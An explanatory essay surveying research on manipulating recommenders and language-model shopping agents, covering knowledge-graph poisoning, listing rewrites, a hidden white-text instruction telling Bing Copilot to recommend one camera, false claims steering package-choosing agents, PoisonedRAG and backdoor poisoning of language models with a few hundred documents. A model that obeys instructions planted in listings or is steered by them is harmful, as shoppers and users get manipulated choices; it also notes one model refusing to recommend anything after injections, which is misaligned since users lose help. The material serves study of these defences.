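A recommender can follow links in a knowledge graph, such as those between films and their directors, from films a user liked to others. An attacker can use the graph without changing it. KGAttack (2022), as Wang and Du describe it, uses a knowledge graph to generate interaction histories for attacking black-box systems. The graph's links between related items help make the histories more plausible, but the attack still consists of fake users.

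An attacker can also write false facts into the knowledge graph that a recommender trains on. Wu, Chen and Huang (2022) point out in *Poisoning attacks against knowledge graph-based recommendation systems using deep reinforcement learning* that these graphs often contain third-party data that somebody could manipulate. Their attacker looks at what the system currently recommends, estimates the effect of adding or deleting particular facts, and learns which combination raises the target item most. After the recommender trained on the altered graph, the target ranked higher in tests on film and investment fund data.

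*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) had already described how to add or delete facts in a knowledge graph to make a chosen fact look more or less plausible. The attack targeted the model that turns the graph into vectors, and the paper did not test it on a recommender.

Random errors do much less harm. *KG4RecEval* (2024) randomly replaced true facts with false ones and measured how high recommenders ranked the items users chose. For most recommenders, this measure stayed between 87% and 102% of its original value, and it improved in some cases.

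Recommenders may still be vulnerable to false facts chosen by an attacker. Random errors may cancel out, as random pixel changes do, while an attacker picks changes that all help one item. But for KTUP, one of the recommenders tested, accuracy fell by only 0.3% on average when every fact was false. KTUP must barely use the graph, so a few false links probably wouldn't change its recommendations much. RippleNet and KGIN, which the researchers think used the graph better on film data, may be easier targets.

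## What changes when a language model compares the products itself?

Most of the recommenders described so far score each item separately, so a seller's text mainly affects the seller's own score. A shopping assistant, by contrast, usually retrieves a short list of candidates, often about ten, and puts their listings into one prompt with the shopper's request. A language model then ranks them or picks one. A model that reorders a retrieved list is called a reranker.

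Any text in the prompt can affect how the model judges all the candidates. A seller can therefore try to influence those judgments by arguing for a product, comparing it with its rivals, or including text that the model takes for an instruction. In these experiments, the model also has no record of which items similar shoppers passed over. Nothing fully replaces the ID term that protected the list in the earlier worked example, although star ratings and review counts provide some of the same protection.

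According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and roughly 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

A seller still has to get onto the short list, and the experiments below mostly skip that step by fixing the list in advance.

### Rewriting one listing out of eight

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight real Amazon products in each of eight categories. An AI agent used a screenshot of the page to choose and buy a product for a typical person. They ran this 200 times per category, shuffling the positions each time, and counted how often the agent chose each product.

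They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A second language model, acting for the seller, received the screenshot, the product's features and all eight market shares, and rewrote the description. The researchers told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Afterwards, they repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles and the new description.

| Buyer model | Average change in market share (percentage points) | Standard error | Largest gain in one category |
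|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.69 | 1.29 | +15.4 (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.64 | 1.32 | +21.8 (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.83 | 1.38 | +23.6 (phone cover) |

A single honest rewrite significantly raised a product's share in six of the 24 combinations of category and model, by 9 to 24 points. These gains are large, since the average share among eight products is 12.5%. The share did not change significantly in the other 18 combinations. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24, so most of the six gains are probably real.

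Factors the platform controls mattered at least as much. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance of selection to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chances.

Newer releases have replaced all three buyer models, so the figures may not apply to current versions. Even within the study, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted sales among the products and changed the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row.

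### The price of one sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure a seller's influence in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. If this happens at a premium of 20%, the sentence is worth as much to the seller as a 20% discount. The study ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines.

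Choice rates at equal prices don't show most of the differences between kinds of added sentence. With each of six kinds, the model chose the product with the added sentence in at least 95% of equal-price trials, but the price increase the sentence could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a model would still tend to choose a $120 pair of headphones with the added sentence over an equivalent $100 pair without it.

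Some of these sentences, if true, give a shopper a reason to buy, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers chose the product. Others only rephrase a fact. One of the largest premiums came from telling the model that 9 in 10 buyers keep one product and 1 in 10 return the other, although both statements describe the same return rate.

The study dates from October 2026, but its main model was GPT-4o, which is older than the models acting as buyers in the mock shop. It gives a better measure of influence but provides little evidence about current models. People also respond to such cues, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that shopping agents frequently responded much more strongly to ratings, order and nudges than people did in earlier studies. The experiments are not directly comparable.

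### Ten listings and a request to flag misleading ones

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on a larger scale in *E-GEO*. They turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable products into 13,746 shopping requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of these requests, they had a model rewrite one listing without access to the request, then measured how many places the listing climbed with each of five rerankers: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

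The effect of rewriting a description depended heavily on which model rewrote it. With a one-sentence prompt to optimise the description, GPT-5 and Claude raised listings by almost 0.6 places on average, while GPT-4o-mini lowered them by 0.36. Following much of the usual advice also lowered rankings. Listings fell by between 1.2 and 2.3 places when GPT-4.1 wrote them in an advertising style, and an authoritative tone lowered rankings with all five rerankers. Praise words had also failed to raise titles in the trained recommenders.

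The researchers then had a language model repeatedly improve each rewriting prompt based on the rankings it produced. Fifteen very different starting prompts ended up with similar advice: keep to the facts, name concrete features, make the text easy to scan and use words that buyers would likely use. With GPT-4.1 still writing the text, the best of the fifteen moved products up about 0.3 places on average, so a seller would have done better to give GPT-5 the one-sentence prompt.

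The rerankers were also instructed to rank manipulative descriptions lower and to list any products that looked questionable. Bagga and colleagues tested 14 deliberately dishonest ways of rewriting product descriptions, including injected instructions, invented reviews and fake awards. Rewrites that were flagged more often generally ranked worse. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of these attacks, while the other three rerankers flagged fewer.

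Sellers can also optimise their prompts to rank well without being flagged. Bagga and colleagues did this with four more prompts, three of them manipulative. Compared with the starting prompts, the optimised ones reduced the share of flagged listings by an average of 60 percentage points and raised listings by an average of 2.2 places. Before optimisation, one prompt that asked for extreme superlatives had every listing flagged and a loss of 4.14 places on GPT-5. Afterwards, less than 8% were flagged and the listings gained 0.52 places.

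The improved prompts eventually called for neutral, factual writing, and Bagga and colleagues conclude that gains under this defence come from better content. That seems right for crude manipulation but is less certain for subtle falsehoods, because a reranker given only the listing cannot check whether a plausible specification is true. Volunteers rated 100 rewrites as faithful to the originals, at 91 out of 100 on average, but those rewrites came from an ordinary optimised prompt, not from the attacks.

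### Fifteen methods on the same lists

In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 published methods on 729 target items, almost all products, in lists of seven to ten. The main ranker was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They then tested the same texts on Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. In the table, a gain of 1 means moving from last place to first, so a gain of 0.1 in a list of ten is 0.9 places.

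The judge, another language model (Qwen2.5-14B), reads a description and decides whether it contains content meant to influence a ranking system. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 6% of the original descriptions. The last column gives the gain on Llama that remains if the platform replaces every flagged edit with the original text.

| Method | Gain on Llama | Gain on GPT-4o-mini | Share the judge flags | Gain left after the judge |
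|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text from gradients (RAF) | 0.026 | 0.013 | 55% | -0.002 |
| Added text from gradients (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 0.034 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Persuasive text, one attempt | 0.053 | 0.053 | 15% | 0.046 |
| Tree search, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 0.096 | 60% | 0.074 |
| Tree search, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 0.099 | 22% | 0.136 |
| General rewrite (Content Improvement) | 0.125 | 0.082 | 31% | 0.108 |
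| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.071 | 76% | 0.020 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.048 | 10% | 0.078 |

Tree search worked best. A language model writes several additions to the description, the ranker scores each one, and the five best become the starting points for the next round. This takes about 74 runs of the ranker per product.

Although the gradient methods use the ranker's own parameters, they did much worse, probably because they optimised the text for a ranking prompt different from the platform's. Ordinary rewrites by a writer that never saw the ranker also did better than the gradient methods.

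The judge was good at spotting garbled text but poor at spotting fluent persuasion. Most of the general rewrites it flagged had not helped the product, so removing them hardly reduced the average gain. The judge also flagged far fewer additions by Qwen than by Llama, possibly because it was itself a Qwen model of the same size.

A filter using a simple list of promotional words caught different edits, including 74% of the general rewrites. Using both filters cut the gain from every rewrite to 0.046 or less, but Qwen's tree search still gained 0.081. Together, the filters also flagged 10% of the original descriptions.

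The methods ranked in a similar order on all four language models, but the gains varied in size, and GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to manipulate. The evaluation setup affected the gains even more than the choice of model. The same StealthRank texts gained 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared one, so gains from different papers are hard to compare.

This probably also explains some of the disagreement with E-GEO, where an authoritative tone lowered products by 1.4 places on GPT-5. A similar instruction raised products by about 0.7 places on Llama-3.1-8B. The E-GEO rerankers were newer, and their prompt warned about manipulation. Either difference could account for the result.

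### Hidden instructions and false arguments

A seller can also try to override the model's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr made web pages for invented cameras and hid an instruction in tiny white letters for the reader's AI to recommend only the camera on that page. When these cameras competed with real brands, Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended them 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

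Later models resisted manipulation better. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions and AI agents chose whom to pay. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted, although strong prompt injections still affected Gemini in one restaurant scenario. Weaker models often responded to injections by sending every payment to the manipulating business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with fake endorsements or false claims of popularity.

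Persuasion is harder to stop because it contains no instruction. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had AI agents choose between two software packages. One package's description included a false sentence about the other, such as a claim that its developers had stopped working on it. In the main test, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 pairs, including some where download counts and update dates strongly favoured the rival. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none with some models to nearly all with others.

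Louck and colleagues examined twelve published defences and explained why none would distinguish a manipulative sentence in a package description from ordinary marketing. The sentence comes from a legitimate publisher through the normal channel, the agent is supposed to base its choice on descriptions, and the user asked it to install a package. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words did not stop the attack, which still succeeded in all 72 attempts.

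One proposed defense is to check whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim, without judging whether the claim is true. Under this rule, publishers could describe their own packages but not a rival's. This would not catch a seller who lies about their own product. The test covered software, but a shop has the same weakness if a seller can write that a competing product is discontinued.

### When every seller does it

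If one seller gains from manipulating a listing, competitors have a reason to do the same. Nestaas and colleagues had Bing Copilot and Perplexity, another AI search engine, choose among four products while varying how many were promoted with injections. A seller got more recommendations by using injections, regardless of how many rivals already did. But when all the sellers used them, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after it encountered several injections.

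Sellers deciding whether to manipulate the model face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this with two sellers of identical products who share a market worth 1. A manipulation works with probability p and costs c. If only one seller succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its original size because shoppers trust the assistant less.

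Suppose p = 0.6, c = 0.01 and β = 0.5. A seller who manipulates alone expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.79, and the honest rival expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If both manipulate, each expects 0.40. Each cell below gives seller A's payoff, then seller B's.

| | B leaves the listing alone | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the listing alone** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.79 |
| **A manipulates** | 0.79, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40 |

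Seller A does better by manipulating whether or not seller B does. A gets 0.79 instead of 0.50 if B doesn't manipulate, and 0.40 instead of 0.20 if B does. The same is true for B, so both manipulate and get 0.40, when they could have had 0.50 if neither had.

The argument assumes that manipulation helps the seller, but often it doesn't. Superlatives lowered products' rankings on GPT-5, and most single rewrites in the mock shop had no effect. If the assistant ranks hyped products lower, a seller's best response to a rival's hype may be to write plainly.

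The dilemma among sellers also depends on widespread manipulation shrinking the market. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested honest rewrites in *C-SEO Bench*, with up to ten of ten sellers adopting them, and found that the average gain fell steadily towards zero as more sellers joined. They call this a zero-sum game, not a dilemma. But they measured the order in which the model cited products, and a ranking has the same number of places whatever the sellers do, so this measure could hardly have shown all of them losing. Nestaas and colleagues counted recommendations, which can fall for every seller.

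If the market does not shrink, β is 1 and two manipulating sellers get 0.49 each. They lose only the cost of the effort, so the dilemma almost disappears. Shoppers may still be worse off. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite competing descriptions of data tools over many rounds. Buyers were harmed little with four of the five seller models. With the fifth, the share of buyers' questions that got an answer fell from 89% to about 30% in one market.

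The rewrites Puerto and colleagues tested were also weak to begin with. In their retail data, the best method raised a product by 0.36 places on GPT-4o-mini, while putting the same listing first in the prompt raised it by 2.77.

Sellers who compete repeatedly might hold back for fear of retaliation. In Hu's model, both leave their listings alone until one manipulates, after which both manipulate forever. Restraint pays if:

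**δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)**

Here δ is how much a seller values next period's profit relative to this period's. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.58 / 0.78 = 0.74, so sellers who value next month's profit at 80% of this month's would hold back. But the model assumes that each seller sees all of the other's actions. Hu notes that real sellers see only rankings and other public signals, which would make restraint harder. Restraint would be harder still in a category with hundreds of sellers.

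A partial defence can also backfire in this model. If the platform cuts the chance of a successful manipulation from 0.6 to 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.23 / 0.281 = 0.82, and the same sellers now prefer to manipulate. Two weaker attacks rarely both succeed, so retaliation does less damage and deters less. The defence backfires this way only if retaliation was already keeping the sellers honest, which is doubtful in a large market.

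In the model, raising the cost of manipulation always helps. If the cost rises from 0.01 to 0.05, for example because the platform penalises sellers it catches, the threshold falls to 0.53 and sellers again do better by holding back. E-GEO's rule that ranks questionable listings lower has a similar effect, but only on manipulation that the reranker detects.

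## How much of the effect survives on a working platform?

The figures for recommenders trained on interaction data come almost entirely from systems that researchers ran on their own computers. A working platform differs from these systems in several ways, most of which probably weaken an attack.

| On a working platform | In most experiments |
|---|---|
| The platform resizes and compresses every upload | The recommender receives the photo exactly as the attacker altered it |
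| Several ranking stages follow one another, each choosing from the previous one's output | One model ranks everything, or the item has a guaranteed place on a shortlist |
| Moderators and automatic filters remove or demote some items | Nothing checks the item |
| Sellers and creators see views and sales | The attacker sees a score or rank after each of up to several hundred attempts |
| People decide whether to click, watch or buy | The experiment ends when the item appears on a list |

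### Edits a creator can really make

REAP, the attack in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, addresses the first of these differences. It changes only the packaging of a new short video. The recommender it targets uses CLIP or SigLIP, two public networks that embed pictures and text in the same space, to turn the cover, the title with its hashtags, and any text on the cover into an item embedding. Text on the cover therefore counts twice, once as part of the picture and once as text.

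REAP combines up to five kinds of edit, all of which creators already make by hand:

- a caption of two to five words on the cover, which a language model proposes after reading titles that are popular with the target audience
- a sticker cut from one of that audience's 50 most-liked covers
- a recolouring towards the palette of such a cover
- a crop of up to 15% on each side
- three hashtags typical of that audience's titles

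The search has a budget of 200 queries per video and works like this:

1. Draw 120 random combinations of these edits.
2. Run each edited upload four times through a simulated platform, which applies video compression, resizes the result, sometimes crops it to a vertical format and saves the cover as a JPEG. The settings vary at random between runs.
3. Measure how far the video climbs for 500 sample users, average over the four runs, and keep the best combination.
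4. Spend the other 80 queries adjusting details such as the caption's position, size and colour.

Step 3 averages over several runs, so the search tends to select edits that survive many compression settings. Wang and colleagues then measured the selected edit's rank gain, in percentage points of the catalogue, on 1,000 other users with new runs of the processing.

The data covered 19,738 MicroLens videos. The researchers attacked 300 cold videos, aiming each at three large audiences unrelated to it: fans of games, anime, and film and TV. Reach is the share of the target audience with the video in their top 500. The hybrid recommender also gives warm videos an ID vector.

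| Measure | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from REAP (points) | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Gain from the same search with random words | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| REAP's gain among users outside the target audiences | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Reach before → after REAP | 1.1% → 17.0% | 1.5% → 15.2% | 1.7% → 7.9% |

A gain of 32.0 points moves a video up about 6,300 places. The top 500 is 2.5% of this catalogue, so the average video appears there for 2.5% of users. On SigLIP, the edited videos went from somewhat below that average to about six times it. The effect was smaller on the hybrid, probably because competing warm videos had click records to support them.

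### Why the pixel attack failed and the captions did not

Wang and colleagues also tested a white-box attack that changed pixels, using 60 videos and two audiences for each. On SigLIP, it reached 91.5% of the target audience when the recommender received the altered files directly, but 0.6% after the simulated processing, below the 1.5% that unedited videos reached in the main test. The attack depends on the combined effect of thousands of small, precisely calculated changes, which resizing and compression disrupt. Large letters on a cover survive this processing, and hashtags are unaffected because they are not part of the image.

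This is a good reason to discount the largest figures for altered photos, at least on platforms that recompress uploads. It also agrees with Liu and Larson's finding that some compression settings cancelled their expert attack. But the comparison may slightly favour REAP. Its search took the processing into account and the pixel attack apparently didn't, although an attacker can optimise pixel changes to survive compression too. The simulation also gave the recommender the exact wording of each added caption instead of reading it from the processed cover, which helps REAP whenever cropping or compression would have made the caption hard to read.

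### What the random words show

To test whether the edits worked by appealing to the target audience, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random words from the dataset's titles in every caption and hashtag. On SigLIP, the random words produced 25.7 of the 32.0 points gained, and well-chosen words added only the remaining 6.3. REAP's edits also raised the videos by 25.6 points among users outside the target audiences, so a cover written for gamers did nearly as well with people who don't watch gaming videos.

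Most of the gain is therefore generic. In the earlier formula, the edits move the item's embedding in a direction that most users' vectors share, and the search finds whatever visible change this recommender overrates. A creator can benefit without understanding the audience, but needs to try many versions. The random words were also selected using 200 queries, so the 25.7-point gain comes from the best of many random edits. A single random caption would presumably gain much less and might even do harm. When a creator repeated the video's own title on the cover, the video fell by 8.5 points among people who had actually commented on it. Ordinary enhancement of the cover gained nothing in a pilot test.

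The fine-tuning in step 4 added little, since the best of the 120 random combinations already gained 28.4 points. The strongest single edits, to cover text and hashtags, gained 15 to 20 points each and about 30 together. An edit chosen on a surrogate, without querying the target recommender, gained 24.0 points, about three quarters of the full effect. However, a surrogate built by the same researchers is probably closer to the target than one a creator could build.

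Adding video frames to the recommender's input gave it very little protection, and REAP still gained 29.2 points by editing the caption and hashtags. Replacing half of the footage with clips from a video popular with the target audience, a real change of content, gained only 9.8. The comparison favours REAP, which chose its edit from many attempts, while the footage swap was a single attempt. Still, a caption and a few hashtags should not count for three times as much as half the video. On a second, smaller dataset of short videos, REAP gained about 31 points.

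### What the simulation leaves out

The REAP tests have no second ranking stage, so they measure how often a video gets into the top 500, roughly the point where a large platform would pass its candidates to a slower, more thorough model. A second model that also relies on covers and titles might make the same mistake, but one with more information might not. Nobody judged whether the edited covers looked natural or whether a viewer would want to click on them. The "users" are people who commented on videos, and comments are an imperfect substitute for views.

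Human viewers may be the most important omission. If most of the gain is generic, the platform will show the video to many people who have no interest in it. They will scroll past, and their skips will count against the video on platforms that learn from them, as TikTok does. The extra exposure may last only until the recommender has enough interaction data. That could be enough for a creator who uploads constantly and needs each video to do well for only a day.

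Real creators get much less feedback than REAP, which uses exact ranks. The tool described in YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* lets a creator compare up to three titles or thumbnails on one video, and a test takes from a few days to two weeks. At three versions per fortnight, 200 attempts would take about two and a half years. The result is only a winner, a tie or an inconclusive test, with no scores for individual users. YouTube picks the winner by watch time, so a thumbnail that draws clicks and then disappoints people can lose to a plainer one. The tool isn't available for Shorts, the short-video format REAP attacks. Creators can still learn by changing their covers from one upload to the next, but this is slow, and the results are noisy because the videos differ in other ways too.

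### What platforms forbid

YouTube's *Spam Policy* bans "maliciously misleading titles, thumbnails, descriptions, or imagery" that get people to click on a video that doesn't deliver what was promised. The policy's example is a clip whose title offers a full sports match. YouTube may remove the video, stop the channel earning money, or issue a warning or a strike, and it can terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. In January 2025, YouTube announced stricter enforcement against titles and thumbnails that promise something the video lacks, especially on news and politics, starting in India.

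A gaming caption on a cooking video might well break this rule. Random words might not, because they create no expectation about the video, yet they produced most of REAP's gain. Facebook's rule fits better. Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) targets accounts whose captions have nothing to do with the post, such as facts about aeroplanes under a picture of a dog, or that use an excessive number of hashtags. Facebook stops paying these accounts and shows their posts only to their followers, which removes the benefit of the manipulation. But three extra hashtags are hardly excessive, and a short caption on a cover isn't obviously spam.

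Shops face a milder form of the problem in keyword stuffing, or packing a title with search terms. According to Amazon's *New product title requirements effective January 21, 2025*, titles had grown longer and sometimes contained redundant wording. The new rules limited most titles to 200 characters, banned several punctuation marks and symbols, and allowed no word more than twice, except small words such as prepositions. Amazon's *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026) lowered the limit to 75 characters for everything except media. Sellers can put another 125 characters in a separate field. Amazon gradually replaces titles that are still too long with AI-written ones, after giving brand owners 14 days to review the replacements.

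These rules would stop some of the attacks on titles. The ban on symbols rules out part of what PuncAttack does, and an AI rewrite would probably undo wording that a seller had tuned for the ranking. Synonyms would still pass, however, and Amazon told sellers that it won't change titles that already comply, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon’s New Product Title Policy Also Applies to Its Own Listings* (2026). Sellers can also edit a title again after Amazon changes it. The two fields together still hold 200 characters, and Amazon's search uses both without preferring either. Amazon's answers cover search but not how its recommendations use the text. The shorter limit also makes things harder for honest sellers. One pointed out on Amazon's forum that industrial parts need their size, material and fitting in the title so buyers can find the right one.

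### Enforcement figures and known cases

Platforms remove a lot of spam, but their figures don't show how much of it involves manipulated titles, covers or tags.

| Platform | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 4.1 million of the 4.9 million channels removed in one quarter | Spam, misleading content and scams together |
| YouTube | 20.7 million videos removed in the second half of 2025 | All violations |
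| Spotify | Over 75 million tracks removed in a year | All music spam |
| Amazon | Over 984 million titles updated after the June 2026 notice | All updates, honest or not |

The first two figures come from Google's *Transparency Report* and *Transparency Center*. When a video breaks several rules, YouTube records only one reason, normally the most severe, so a misleading thumbnail on a scam video would probably count as a scam. Years are also hard to compare because YouTube renamed the spam category in September 2025 and moved some channel removals into it from another category.

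In September 2025, Spotify listed "SEO hacks" (tricks to rank higher in search) among the spam tactics it was fighting, along with mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks. It announced a filter that tags uploaders and tracks that use these tactics and stops recommending them. Spotify planned to introduce the filter slowly to avoid penalising the wrong people, which suggests it expected some false alarms.

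The best-documented case of manipulated packaging involves film trailers. A month after Marvel released its first *Fantastic Four* trailer, the NZ Herald found that four of the top six YouTube search results for it were fakes. Three came from a channel called Screen Culture, and their preview images advertised scenes that weren't in the official material. For a short time, fake versions had more views than the real trailer.

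YouTube suspended two fake-trailer channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, from its revenue-sharing programme, and readmitted them after they made corrections. They went back to breaking the rules on spam and misleading metadata, and YouTube closed both in December 2025, as TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers* reports. By then they had well over a billion views between them. Misleading packaging can clearly be part of a successful business on a large platform, and the penalty may come late. But the case doesn't show how many of those views came from the packaging, because the channels also made footage to match, had subscribers, and benefited from searches for films that people already wanted to see.

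Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how far manipulated content raises an item in a live recommender that learns from interaction data. The closest result is the Bing Copilot test by Nestaas and colleagues, but that attack gave direct instructions to an AI search assistant. To measure the effect on a video platform, an outside researcher would have to mislead real viewers and probably break the platform's rules. YouTube could measure it more easily, since its A/B tests already show different viewers different titles and thumbnails for the same video.

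## Does side information widen the attack surface?

A recommender's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can influence it. Side information always widens it, because sellers and creators supply the titles, photos and tags. How much this matters depends on what an attacker could already do without side information, mainly by opening fake accounts. Side information clearly gives attackers more room with new items and in recommenders that rank by content alone. It gives them less extra room with established items on platforms that also learn from clicks.

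Side information can also narrow the attack surface. Fake users achieved little against RecFormer, which has no ID vectors. In tests by Gu and colleagues, fake users reached far fewer users on recommenders that also used review text than on a ratings-only one. An attacker probably gains less from fake clicks when a platform gives more weight to content.

### What a handful of fake accounts can do

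Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 0.1% and 0.05%, or 1 to 15 fake accounts on their datasets. Their attacker has half of the interaction data and does not know how the recommender works.

The attacker first looks for a "trigger item" that is easy to promote to the chosen audience. They take one promotion step for each candidate on a surrogate model and pick the item that responds most. Every fake account then interacts with both the trigger and the target, and the attacker tunes the rest of its history. After retraining, the platform's model places the two items close together, so people who see the trigger also tend to see the target.

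The table shows the share of the chosen audience whose top 20 recommendations included the target item. The recommender used matrix factorisation, and the number of fake accounts was 0.1% of the number of users.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Older fake-user attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
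| Steam | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

All the percentages for books are multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% is probably 12 people, reached using 10 accounts. The audience in that case was a cluster of users with similar histories. With a random third of all users as the audience, exposure was 0.40%, and for books in the less popular half of the catalogue it was between 0.07% and 0.15%. An average book in this catalogue reaches about 0.10%, so the attack raised obscure books to roughly average exposure. PUDA did about the same for its obscure products, but used far more accounts.

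A standard detector rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones, with an AUC of at most 0.22 (0.5 is chance). A platform could have caught most of them by inverting the scores, but it would have had little way of knowing to do so. A detector that looked for unusual pairs of items did better, with an AUC of 0.72. When only 30% of the fake accounts held both items, its AUC fell to 0.61, but exposure also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

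*AlignPoison* keeps item metadata, prompts and semantic IDs fixed, so its effect does not come from changes to content. It pairs each obscure target with a very popular product and injects fake histories in which a user chooses the popular product and then the target. The attacker queries the recommender to find short item sequences that already lead it to suggest the popular product, and starts these histories with them.

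Injected histories made up 0.5% of the training data, or about 180 histories for industrial products if each training example counts as one history. Among people whose latest item was the popular product, the share with the target in their top ten rose by 36.7 percentage points on industrial products, 21.5 on office products and 23.2 on short videos. With random starting items, the rise on industrial products was 19.9 points, so the pairing alone accounted for just over half of the effect there.

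These gains apply only to people who have just chosen the popular product. If that were one user in twenty, a rise of 36.7 points would put the target on about an additional 1.8% of all lists. The gains also depended on placing the popular product just before the target in the fake histories. Without that placement, random histories produced a gain of only 0.3 points on industrial products, and the best alternative, histories full of popular items, produced 9.5. A fake-account detector set to flag 1% of genuine users caught at most 1.2% of the injected ones, about what random flagging would catch.

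A platform that ignored all side information would still be open to both attacks.

### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Ten fake accounts are cheap, but an attack that needs 0.05% of users would take 500 accounts on a platform with a million users and 50,000 on one with a hundred million. Nobody appears to have tested whether a recommender attack needs a fixed share of users or a fixed number. If a fixed number were enough, fake accounts would be cheap on every platform, and editing a listing instead would save an attacker little.

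For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

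This probably doesn't carry over to recommenders. Hardly any clean document contains the secret phrase, so training on clean text doesn't give the model a different response to it. A popular product appears in hundreds or thousands of genuine histories that show what people chose next, and the target item has to compete with those choices for a few places on a list. More genuine users would mean more competition. An item edited after training doesn't have to outweigh anything in the training data.

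An attacker first has to get material into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes a cheap way to do this. Large image datasets of the time often contained only web addresses and captions, so users had to download the pictures themselves. When a domain expired, anyone could buy it and serve different pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a local test, replacing 1,000 images made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

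Sellers can do something similar by changing a photo after a moderator has approved it. But a marketplace normally keeps its own copy of each photo and knows which account uploaded it, while the people who compiled these datasets had neither. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and six of the datasets adopted such checks. A marketplace could not reject every changed file, because honest sellers update their photos too.

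### Planted texts in a retrieval collection

Many AI assistants look up texts in a collection before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This setting is closer to item content because the system compares embeddings and a new text takes effect without retraining. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five texts per question to a collection of 2.68 million and got the answer they wanted 97% of the time, without being able to query the system or read the collection.

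Each planted text has one part that resembles the question, so that the system retrieves the text, and another that leads the language model to the false answer. An edited title in an embedding-based recommender only needs to be retrieved, but in a shopping assistant, where a language model reads the listings, it must also mislead the model.

The attacker in this experiment knew the exact question, while a seller has to appeal to many users whose vectors are hidden. The attacker could also fill most of the retrieved places. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks of this kind work only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. A seller would need several listings for the same product to crowd out rivals in this way.

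### Praise in a tool's description

AI agents often choose tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, from a directory in which each provider describes its own tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a request and two tools that could each meet it, and required them to call one. Adding four kinds of empty praise to one description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. The gain was 31 to 35 points on types of tool set aside for a final check. List order had a larger effect than praise, as the tool listed first won by 72 points when the two descriptions were identical.

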